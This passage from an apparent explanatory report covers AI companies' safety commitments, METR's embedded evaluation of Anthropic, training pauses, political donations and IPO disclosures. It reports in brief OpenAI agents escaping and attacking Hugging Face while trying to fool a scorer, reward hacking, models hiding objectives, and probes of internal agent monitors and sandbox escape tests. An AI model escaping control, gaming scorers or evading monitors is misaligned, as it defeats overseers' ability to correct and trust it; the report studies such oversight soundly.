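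METR agreed with Anthropic's August report that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought the public version understated how much research was speeding up. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in that version that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate of a speedup just below twofold and said a higher figure seemed plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the private version's indicators.

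At 1.97 times the old pace, two years' worth of progress takes a year and about six days. Anthropic's public statement was therefore accurate on its central estimate, but it implied a comfortable margin that the company did not have. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In Anthropic's defense, the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, according to the private report, and most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the company had not yet crossed its threshold in July.

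The difference mattered because a doubling is one of the tests in the company's policy. As Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic can meet its threshold for automated research in either of two ways:

- A model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.
- The company could observe or expect as much progress in one year as it would previously have made in two. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

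Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 of the policy that the second test concerns the progress of AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. It described the change as minor, but a test based on productivity would be met much earlier, because Cotra estimated that researchers would have to work several times as fast for overall progress to double.

On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. Zinner reports that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. It had been moving toward this statement for two weeks. The first version of the filing, on 26 October, warned that the company might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. A week later, it added that this had already happened. The day before the final amendment, it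 wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it was uncertain. That is compatible with the 10 November statement, which was about the company's expected rate of progress rather than a single model.

Investors can sue over false statements in such a filing, so Anthropic has reason to be careful, but also to disclose every risk it can think of. The filing is therefore not conclusive evidence that progress has doubled. Outsiders can't easily check that claim. Zinner notes that Anthropic kept METR from discussing some material, including its forecasts for future models, and that Anthropic does not specify in the filing which models it means or how much acceleration it expects from them.

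### What the threshold requires

Anthropic does not have to pause now that it has met the threshold. Its policy instead sets out work that the company plans to do:

- Record all critical AI development inside the company, and use AI to look through the records for security threats and suspicious behavior by staff or by AI systems. Anthropic calls this having "eyes on everything".
- Pursue ambitious research on security.
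- Assess its models' alignment systematically, by examining their internal workings and by trying to provoke bad behavior.
- Get better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the outsiders in its established reward programs put together.
- Report on its progress and findings, with outside review.

The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but with the caveat that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In the filing, Anthropic said it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied.

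If AI does most of the research, people may no longer understand what is happening in their own company, according to the filing. The list addresses this problem, but most of its items describe work to pursue rather than standards to meet before the next model. A company could fall behind on all of those items and keep training. Under the 2023 promise, by contrast, missing safeguards were a reason to stop.

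### When the companies did stop

OpenAI has twice paused some of its training. On 18 August, after the Hugging Face attack, it announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI has its strongest models continually test whether they can get out.

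OpenAI also built a central system that can, within 35 seconds of an order, stop a training job's model from producing output. This would have helped in July only if somebody had given the order, and the company's first security alert came eight days after the break-in. The system is therefore useful mainly with better monitoring.

The two pauses lasted a total of about three and a half weeks, but how much they set OpenAI back is hard to judge. The first covered only some training, and OpenAI could keep selling its existing models during both. Its staff could presumably do other useful work in the meantime. OpenAI itself supplied the account of what stopped and for how long.

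Anthropic's delay is longer and did not follow an accident. In November Amodei wrote that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. It therefore delayed the start of pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment. Amodei said he would postpone training further if necessary, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). He also announced an experimental 14-day wait before new frontier models help build their successors.

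Amodei did not estimate how much the delay would set Anthropic back, but he said that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is between 12% and 23% of that lead. The actual setback may be smaller, because Anthropic can use the same computers to improve or run its existing models while it waits, and because the new model might not have been quite ready to train in November anyway. The news reports of the delay rely on Amodei's essay. METR's staff inside the company would be well placed to confirm whether the training run was otherwise ready and what the 100 employees are now doing.

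The delay still counts in Anthropic's favor because it went further than the company had told investors it would. Mowshowitz had concluded from the October filing that, apart from hosting embedded evaluators, Anthropic would not act alone to slow frontier development. About a month later, the company announced that it was doing so to a limited extent.

None of these stops depended on the old pause pledges. OpenAI acted after its agents had escaped, and Amodei presented Anthropic's delay as a voluntary step to a higher standard. Executives chose to stop in these cases and could decide differently next time. Outsiders will be able to judge in January whether Anthropic has held itself to that higher standard only if they know what it is and who decides whether the company has met it.

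## Does self-interest explain the warnings?

Sacks and others think the warnings serve AI companies by impressing investors, burdening smaller rivals or giving the leaders permission to coordinate. We can't tell from the warnings alone whether executives believe them, because a sincere executive and a cynical one could publish the same essay. It therefore matters that Anthropic gave something up when it delayed training for six weeks, while Amodei gave up little more than the time it took to write his essays.

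### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it requires no sacrifice and nobody can hold the speaker to it. A costly signal is an act that shows belief because someone without that belief would be unlikely to make the sacrifice it requires. A man who says a bridge is unsafe may say so because he dislikes the mayor, but if he drives an extra hour every day to avoid the bridge, he probably believes it is unsafe.

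An example with invented numbers shows how much stronger a costly act can be than a warning as evidence of sincerity. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a company believes its warning. A company that believes the warning has a 90% chance of issuing it, and one that doesn't has a 60% chance, because warnings are good for business. A sincere company has a 50% chance of taking the costly act, and an insincere one has a 10% chance. Out of 1,000 such companies, 300 would be sincere.

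| | Sincere companies that do it | Insincere companies that do it | Chance that a company doing it is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue a warning | 270 of 300 | 420 of 700 | 270 / 690 = 39% |
| Take the costly act | 150 of 300 | 70 of 700 | 150 / 220 = 68% |

The act more than doubles the observer's estimate that the company is sincere, while the warning barely changes it. A sincere company is five times as likely as an insincere one to perform the act, but only 1.5 times as likely to give the warning. The act is therefore better evidence, even though half of sincere companies never perform it.

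The result depends heavily on the assumed 0.1 probability that an insincere company would act the same way. Such a company might also take one impressive step to make its warnings more convincing. If that probability is 0.4 instead, the act raises the estimate only to 35%.

A sincere warning can also be wrong. The developers in METR's 2025 trial believed that AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. Even an observer certain that Amodei believes his warnings would still need separate evidence that AI is dangerous.

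Anthropic's delay is fairly good evidence that its warnings are sincere, because the delay was costly and no accident forced it. But as Lotz noted, Amodei announced it less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut. By then the news could no longer lower the price the company got for its shares. Announcing it before the sale would have been more convincing.

The company's dispute with the Pentagon has probably cost it more. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for any lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals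 panel upheld the designation in September. This is good evidence that Anthropic is willing to lose business over a principle, but weaker evidence that it expects to lose control of AI, because a company could object to surveillance without having that fear.

### People with less to gain

Many people without a commercial reason to exaggerate the danger are as worried as the companies, which we would not expect if the companies had invented it for commercial reasons. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks. Yoshua Bengio is also worried, and he does not run a company that sells frontier models. Miles Brundage and Jacob Coxon voiced their concerns when they left the labs. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him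 keep the shares.

These people have some self-interest. Former employees may still own shares, and academics gain attention and funding from a frightening subject. Many of them also know one another, so their opinions are not fully independent. But none of this explains why they would want to keep startups out of the market, the motive Sacks attributes to Anthropic.

Some current employees have also made statements that can't have been convenient. According to The State of AI, Hubinger wrote in September that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". This was about three weeks before the company expected to describe its risks to investors. A company advertising a dangerous product would more naturally claim to know how to control it.

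So people outside the companies share their fear, but not necessarily their remedies. Hinton and Bengio support prohibiting superintelligence until it is safe, which would hurt Anthropic and OpenAI far more than pacing would. Other academics with no models to sell, including Kapoor and Narayanan, doubt that the danger is where the companies say it is.

### What they said before they had companies

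Amodei was worried about AI safety before he had a company to promote. In 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic, he was the lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* while working at Google. The paper describes reward hacking, in which a system earns its score without doing the job. One example is a cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess, so it closes its eyes. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were also trying to fool a scorer.

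The 2016 paper is good evidence that Amodei's interest in the subject is genuine. But he and his co-authors deliberately wrote about practical accidents rather than extreme scenarios, and they did not ask anyone to slow down. Because his current forecasts and proposals are much newer, the paper can't rule out that commercial interest influenced them.

Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. His views on what to do about it have been less steady. In May 2023 he asked the Senate for an agency to license the most powerful models. Two years later, he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous, and in September 2026 he backed pacing. He may have had good reasons each time, since both the technology and foreign competition had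 changed. Still, the test provides stronger evidence of his concern about the danger than of his commitment to any remedy.

### Who would pay for the rules they support

A company that wanted regulation only to hurt competitors would support rules that burden them more than itself and oppose rules that restrict its own work. The companies' positions on state bills are useful evidence because the bills were specific and had a chance of passing.

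California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe, submit to audits and be able to shut their models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Musk supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In 2025 California passed SB 53, a milder law that mainly requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Its strictest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The final version of New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar to SB 53.

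| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Opposed it and preferred federal rules |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Endorsed it before it passed | Did not endorse it; asked California to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead |
| RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | Welcomed it after the signing | Welcomed it after the signing |
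| Federal preemption | Opposed the 2025 attempt to block state laws; wants federal law to set a minimum | Asked for relief from state laws in 2025 |

*Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) makes the critics' case by arguing that Anthropic publicly opposed SB 1047 and then endorsed the far weaker SB 53. This leaves out Anthropic's cautious support for SB 1047 after legislators amended it, but the pattern is real. In 2024, Anthropic sought changes to SB 1047 that included limits on the state's power to enforce the rules before any harm occurred. In 2025, it endorsed SB 53, which required it to publish a kind of document it had published voluntarily since 2023.

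SB 53 therefore required little change from Anthropic, or from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which also had frameworks. Its revenue threshold exempted small companies from its strictest duties. Supporting such a law is poor evidence of either a plot against startups or a willingness to sacrifice. Because the law required so little of Anthropic, Karpf's complaint that the company likes rules it already follows still largely holds.

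Amodei's position on preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws on the same matter, is mixed evidence of self-interest. The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that he opposed in 2025 offered no federal rules in their place, and the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1. In a November 2026 passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wrote that federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. This would expose Anthropic to more regulation, which counts against the idea that it wants a single law written to suit itself. But different rules in every state would add to the fixed costs that weigh most on small companies.

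Amodei now wants the government to limit the speed of AI-assisted research. This is a better test, because a limit could badly hurt Anthropic's business. AI's help appears to have sped up Anthropic's progress much more than Google DeepMind's, so a limit would at first restrict Anthropic more. It would also restrict recursive self-improvement. Based on Anthropic's stock-market filing, Mowshowitz concludes that recursive self-improvement is the company's core business plan and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it.

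However, slowing everyone down can help whoever is ahead. Suppose Anthropic leads a rival by three months and a law halves the speed of both. The rival then needs six months to reach Anthropic's current position, so Anthropic can sell the best model for longer. Whether the company gains overall depends on whether it earns more from staying ahead than it loses from the delay to its own next model. Nobody has published a good estimate of either amount, so this test does not rule out self-interest, but it does count against the claim that none of Amodei's proposals would cost his company money.

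### Where the political money went

Political donations by OpenAI's executives make the company's record look less consistent. Leading the Future, a super PAC that generally opposes strict AI rules, started in August 2025. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the group started with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, helped found it.

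Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July to Public First Action, a group that two former members of Congress had set up to counter Leading the Future, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026). Amodei personally gave $1 million to a super PAC that supports AI regulation, according to Baeza Garcia's *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (2026).

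| Group | Position | Known donors | Amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Against strict AI rules | Andreessen Horowitz, Conway, Brockman and his wife | More than $100 million at launch; $28.4 million spent by mid-October |
| Public First Action, a nonprofit | For AI rules | Anthropic | $40 million from Anthropic, none of it for elections |
| Public First's super PACs | For AI rules | Amodei, among others | $1 million from Amodei; at least $3 million to a group backing Scott Wiener, SB 1047's author |
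| Guardrails Alliance | Against Leading the Future's candidates | Not named in the reports | $1.65 million in donations announced in October; $1.2 million spent |
| Tomorrow Together | For AI safety | Not named in the reports | $4 million in spending announced |

Anthropic's ban on using its $40 million donation to Public First Action for elections is weaker than it sounds, because the group can spend the money on lobbying and issue advertisements, which could free other donors' money for campaigns. The group also announced a $15 million project to win over conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

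The two sides fought hardest over Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two networks spent $21.3 million on his race, out of $50.7 million across all the primaries. Hashim and Irwin put Leading the Future's share at $8.2 million, which leaves roughly $13 million from the Public First side. Bores lost, but the winner has since endorsed aggressive federal regulation of AI companies.

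OpenAI welcomed the RAISE Act, but a political fund backed by OpenAI's president, Brockman, then spent $8.2 million against the man who wrote it. Brockman donated his own money, and a company's executives don't have to agree about politics. But Lehane's job is to represent OpenAI to governments, so his involvement makes it hard to treat the fund as purely private. Andreessen Horowitz, the fund's other main backer, is an OpenAI investor.

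Many OpenAI employees objected to Brockman's support for an AI super PAC. He and his wife had promised $50 million in total (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*), but at the end of September he told staff that he had no plans to give the second half (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) traces the dispute through internal messages. Meanwhile, some OpenAI and Anthropic employees were funding the opposing committees. Brockman had also recently signed the companies' safety accord with Trump, which promised independent audits. The Taiwanese financial news outlet 鉅亨網 noted the contrast with his donation in *OpenAI總裁捐2500萬美元挺反監管陣營 安全承諾遭質疑*.

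Brockman's retreat is weak evidence of a change of heart, because opposing regulation had become unpopular. Conway regretted giving to the fund at all, according to a spokesman. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) calculates that crypto and AI super PACs together spent $250 million on the midterms, including about $80 million from the AI groups. It also finds that most of the two industries' money in competitive races backed losing candidates. Most of the Republicans AI super PACs supported also lost, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). By November, supporting regulation was much less risky for a company than it had been a year earlier.

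Anthropic's spending matches what its leaders say, and it began before the summer's incidents. But its two donations total $40 million, a small sacrifice for a company that took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter. They equal a little over five hours of revenue. A company pursuing regulatory capture would also pay for regulation, so the money shows that Anthropic wants AI laws, which few of its critics deny, but not why it wants them.

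### The stock listing

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft filing for a stock listing, so Amodei was already preparing to sell shares when he published his September essay. The shares began trading on 19 November. They closed the first day at just over $97, 17% above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The company raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

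Anthropic had a strong motive to impress investors. Mowshowitz calculated from the filing that the company had $131 billion on hand and had committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power. Anthropic can pay for much of that from future revenue, but only if investors and lenders expect the revenue to arrive.

The personal finances of Anthropic's founders don't settle whether self-interest explains their warnings. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Ojha reports that they have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and rejects the idea that Amodei is stoking fear to protect his market. But a pledge is weak evidence until they hand over the money, and someone who plans to give away a fortune can still want a larger one. The founders have also kept 50.1% of the ordinary shareholder vote, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), while the company's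 Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board. This arrangement makes it harder for investors to force the company to cut safety work, but it also makes more depend on the founders' own motives.

On the other side, the listing increased the legal and financial risk of making false statements. Investors can sue over them, and the company, the directors and officers who sign the filing, and the banks that sell the shares can all be liable. The State of AI noted that existential risk had been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss" for five years. In October, the company had to discuss it in a document that carried legal liability.

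Anthropic warned in writing of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted by Nolan) and acknowledged that people inside the company share the concern. It also wrote that it might become less able to measure its models' alignment as they got better at hiding their objectives, and that perhaps no insurer could cover a catastrophic AI incident. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk section ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's.

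The length of the filing's risk disclosures proves little. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) points out that the law requires companies to disclose risks to investors. A company is also much more likely to be sued for leaving out a risk that came true than for listing one that never did. The filing is therefore better evidence against the view that Anthropic secretly considers the danger absurd than for any particular estimate of that danger.

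Disclosing a risk of human extinction also does little to hurt a company's share price. An investor who believed in the risk would have no reason to buy another company's shares instead, since those would be worthless too. Warnings about delays, lawsuits and uninsurable accidents matter more to the share price because investors would survive those events and bear the losses. Anthropic also told investors that its safety positions could bring "political backlash", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. Axios, as quoted in Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026), reported that the company had no plans to change its behavior. Telling investors this would be unhelpful if the warnings were meant to please them.

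If warning about AI's dangers helped sell shares, Anthropic should have emphasized those dangers in its IPO filing. But Mowshowitz, who thinks the danger is very real, read the filing as mentioning existential risk only briefly, treating alignment as a mostly ordinary problem and playing down how much the company would give up for safety. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, similarly complained that the filing contained little about the risks to people other than investors. This is evidence against the hype theory, but it doesn't entirely favor Anthropic, because it suggests that the company changes its emphasis to suit its audience.

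### Which charges survive

The claim that the companies made up the danger fails the first two tests. People with no models to sell fear the same thing, some more strongly, and Amodei and Altman were writing about AI's dangers before they had AI companies to promote. The narrower claim that the companies exaggerate the danger to excite investors is harder to rule out, but the subdued filing makes it less likely in Anthropic's case.

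The regulatory capture explanation passes the third test in a weaker form. Anthropic has tended to support rules it already follows, and in 2024 it asked for a stricter bill to be softened, so legislators should be wary of treating its proposals as neutral advice. The stronger version, that the rules exist to crush small competitors, fits badly with a law that exempts those competitors from its strictest duties and with a speed limit that would restrict Anthropic itself. If Amodei abandons the speed limit once a bill containing one has a real chance of passing, the stronger version will be worth reconsidering.

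OpenAI does worst on the fourth test. Its spending doesn't fit Sacks's theory, since a company scheming for heavy regulation would not want its president to fund opponents of regulation. It fits the simpler criticism that OpenAI's leaders have warned about AI while people at the top of the company worked against rules to control it. Pachocki may well mean everything he wrote, and the employees who objected to Brockman's donations may well be sincere too, but the company has not yet brought its political spending into line with their views.

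## Can outsiders check a company's preparations?

Anyone can look up a company's political donations, but the companies hold most of the evidence about how fast their models are improving and how well their safeguards work. People on every side of the dispute need that evidence. Supporters of pacing need to know whether rivals have slowed down, because no company will hold back for long if it can't confirm that the others are doing the same. Critics of Anthropic's six-week delay would like to know whether the model was otherwise ready to train in November. Sacks cannot test Pachocki's forecast of recursive self-improvement. Narayanan has said that companies' internal records could change his mind about how gradually AI will affect society.

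### How embedded evaluation works

Outside testing used to consist mainly of specialists examining a model shortly before release. OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 outsiders examined areas including deception, hacking and laboratory planning. These tests reveal little about how a company trains its models or what its staff do with them before release. In September Amodei proposed that evaluators work inside each company to check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both the training process and the finished model.

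Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September, and on 15 October it announced an arrangement with METR. Based on EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) and METR's earlier work at the company, the METR arrangement runs roughly as follows:

1. Anthropic gives six METR employees equipment, a workspace and internal tools, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams.
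2. The evaluators study test scores, training measurements and monitoring records, and interview staff. They may also attack a safeguard to see whether it holds.
3. METR writes up what it found. Anthropic cannot veto the findings.
4. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in certain predefined categories. Anthropic decides whether a passage falls into one of them.
5. METR publishes the rest.

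Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see that material and tell the public what they conclude from it. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and Accenture, but gives them less access and more limited rights to publish.

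OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *Scheming research*, Apollo describes its work on OpenAI's models as testing for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. Transluce builds tools for understanding how AI systems behave, and Goodfire studies their internal workings.

| | Anthropic's terms for METR | OpenAI's terms for its four assessors |
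|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | METR publishes; Anthropic has no veto | Each assessor publishes independently |
| Redactions | Predefined categories, which Anthropic interprets | Confidential information |
| Delays | None announced | OpenAI may request them |

Anthropic's terms are better for METR on paper, but OpenAI has four assessors with different skills, who may notice different problems. The biggest weakness in OpenAI's terms is the agreed scope, which a company can use to keep evaluators away from an awkward subject. When outside investigators studied the Hugging Face attack, their agreement with OpenAI excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, which was one of the things outsiders most wanted to know.

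Delays also matter if models are improving quickly. METR's review of the risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July came out nearly four months later, on 5 November, by which time Anthropic had newer models.

### What METR could publish

METR's November assessment of how fast Anthropic was speeding up is the best test so far of what an evaluator can tell the public. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, according to Brinsa, and got more access than it expected. But Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR did not ask for or receive access to try the unreleased models itself.

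METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic's description of its own acceleration, and Anthropic did not stop it from doing so. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

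Anthropic's reason for withholding evidence is serious. If the evidence shows which uses of AI speed up research the most, publishing it could make the whole industry go faster, which Amodei wants to prevent. But the same reason applies to nearly anything interesting about acceleration, and withholding it also protects Anthropic's commercial lead. Outsiders can't tell how much of the withheld material was dangerous to publish and how much was merely valuable to a competitor. Anthropic could reduce this problem by showing the same material to a second evaluator, who would publish only whether it agreed with METR.

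Readers can still learn a fair amount. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic therefore could not secretly remove inconvenient evidence. The published benchmark scores also point to some acceleration, even without the redacted evidence.

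Readers can't check how METR weighed the possible causes, so they have to take its estimate of AI's contribution largely on trust. Brinsa reported that METR itself wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Publishing the redacted evidence would not have settled everything, because much of it had several plausible interpretations and the METR team was not unanimous.

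The assessment does not fully test the October terms, because METR did most of the work before Anthropic announced them and Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the resulting report, not only information in predefined categories. METR's next report should show whether the narrower redaction right makes a difference. It may not if one of the categories covers commercially sensitive information in general.

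An earlier procedure gave companies even more control. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company received a private report and then approved which non-public information METR could disclose. A company could therefore keep information out by doing nothing, whereas under the October terms Anthropic has to ask for its removal.

### How independent is METR?

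In the newsletter post *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) answered "No." The post came out a month before Anthropic announced its terms, but most of Gyges's objections still apply.

Anthropic invited METR in and can make it leave, so METR has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Expelling METR would embarrass Anthropic, which has presented embedded evaluators as an example for the industry, but that is a weak deterrent if the alternative is a damaging report about a model worth billions of dollars.

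Gyges also thinks METR is much too small. It had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, and Gyges guessed that only a tiny fraction of METR's staff worked directly on evaluating models. METR lists 27 technical staff, so that guess may be too low, but METR is still far smaller than Anthropic. After its hacking incidents, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that a scan had flagged. Six people who each read one transcript a minute for eight hours a day would need almost 13 working years to read them all.

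Six people could instead read a random sample. If they read 3,000 transcripts, about a day's work, and found no misconduct, they could be 95% confident that it occurred in fewer than about one in 1,000 flagged transcripts. There could still be around 9,000 cases. A small team is therefore better at testing whether a safeguard works than at finding every time it failed. METR's *Updates* describes two such tests. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Later, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI and also found vulnerabilities.

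Another objection concerns METR's funding. SE Gyges points out that METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which received funding from the charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving. Coefficient's main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND program that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects that Coefficient expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof.

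METR replies that it is funded by donations, has never accepted funding from AI companies, and cannot accept donations from frontier companies' employees or at their direction. It also has a small contract with the European AI Office. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. If the RAND grant is part of that total, it accounts for about 14%. METR would probably survive without the grant.

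METR accepts large numbers of free tokens, the units in which AI companies sell the use of their models. Gyges considers these equivalent to cash. An evaluator has to run the models it tests, and paying the company for access would hardly make it more independent. But METR also uses free tokens for general research and engineering, and a company could withdraw that benefit if it disliked a report.

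### Pay and friendships

Karpf doubts that evaluators can resist the companies' salaries. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that if evaluators have the same skills as the company employees at the next desk but earn a fifth as much, they will eventually apply for jobs like theirs. Evaluators who hope to work at Anthropic may hesitate to write a harsh report about it.

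METR may be able to pay more than Karpf assumes. Its $71 million would pay 35 employees $400,000 a year each for about five years, if it spent the money on nothing else. It could not match the eight- or nine-figure offers that Karpf says top engineers receive. Requiring evaluators to wait before joining a company they had assessed would address the conflict of interest more directly than higher pay, but it would also make recruiting harder.

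Money would not remove METR's social ties to AI companies. In a passage Gyges quotes, METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to these companies' employees, and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that accounting rules would disqualify an auditor with comparable ties. METR says it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. Readers can use these disclosures to discount a favorable report, but they can't tell from them how much to discount it. Gyges suggests that an accounting firm publicly review METR's conflicts, which would cost little and give outsiders more information for judging its reports.

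METR's record is the best evidence that these ties have not made it timid. In May it publicly criticized the argument in Anthropic's February risk report, although it depends on the company for access. But none of METR's published criticisms has yet forced Anthropic to give up a release, and its November finding even supported Amodei's case that AI was speeding up. METR will face a harder test if it ever concludes that a finished, profitable model is too dangerous to use.

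METR has also claimed less for itself than its critics suggest. In an earlier clarification of its role, it said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anyone or that it provided meaningful oversight. Amodei, not METR, compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors.

### Bank supervisors and Arthur Andersen

Some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee, as Amodei wrote, but Karpf objects that they are there only because the government requires it. American examiners can demand a bank's records, and the bank can't make them leave. Their agencies can order a bank to stop a dangerous practice, fine it or remove its executives. The law also makes senior examiners wait a year after leaving their agency before they can take a job at a bank they oversaw.

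Bank examiners keep most of their findings secret, but their agencies can still act on them. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, and its influence comes mainly from publishing its findings, so redactions weaken it more than secrecy weakens bank examiners.

Karpf thinks Amodei's plan is closer to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. In 2000, Andersen received $25 million for auditing Enron's accounts and $27 million for other services. Andersen also kept staff in Enron's offices, and Enron hired some of Andersen's employees.

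Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, stood to lose a valuable client if it objected. The lack of a government mandate can't explain the failure, because the law already required Enron to have an outside auditor. Congress responded by creating a board to oversee auditors and banning them from selling many other services to the companies they audit. METR takes no fees from Anthropic, so it avoids the conflict that did the most damage at Enron.

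Accenture is a better fit for Karpf's comparison. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture to test its newest models and safeguards, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also Anthropic's largest customer for Claude Code, its programming tool. (It was once Andersen's consulting arm, though it had separated before Enron collapsed.)

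If all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, it would add $200 million a year, or about 0.3%, to revenue of around $70 billion. Even a share that small could influence a report. Enron supplied well under 1% of Andersen's revenue, but the partners who handled the account still had a lot to lose. Anthropic acknowledged the problem when it announced the deal, saying that pooled or government funding would be better but that neither existed yet.

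### Safety cases

Even an independent evaluator needs something specific to check. Writing for herself rather than for METR, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about loss of control are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. A safety case is more precise because it sets out a specific claim, the argument for it and the evidence behind each step. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil rigs have long written safety cases.

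Suppose a company wants its staff to use a new coding agent for 200,000 tasks. It claims that the agent is unlikely to do serious harm outside its sandbox, and offers this argument (all the numbers are invented):

| Step in the argument | Evidence | What could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
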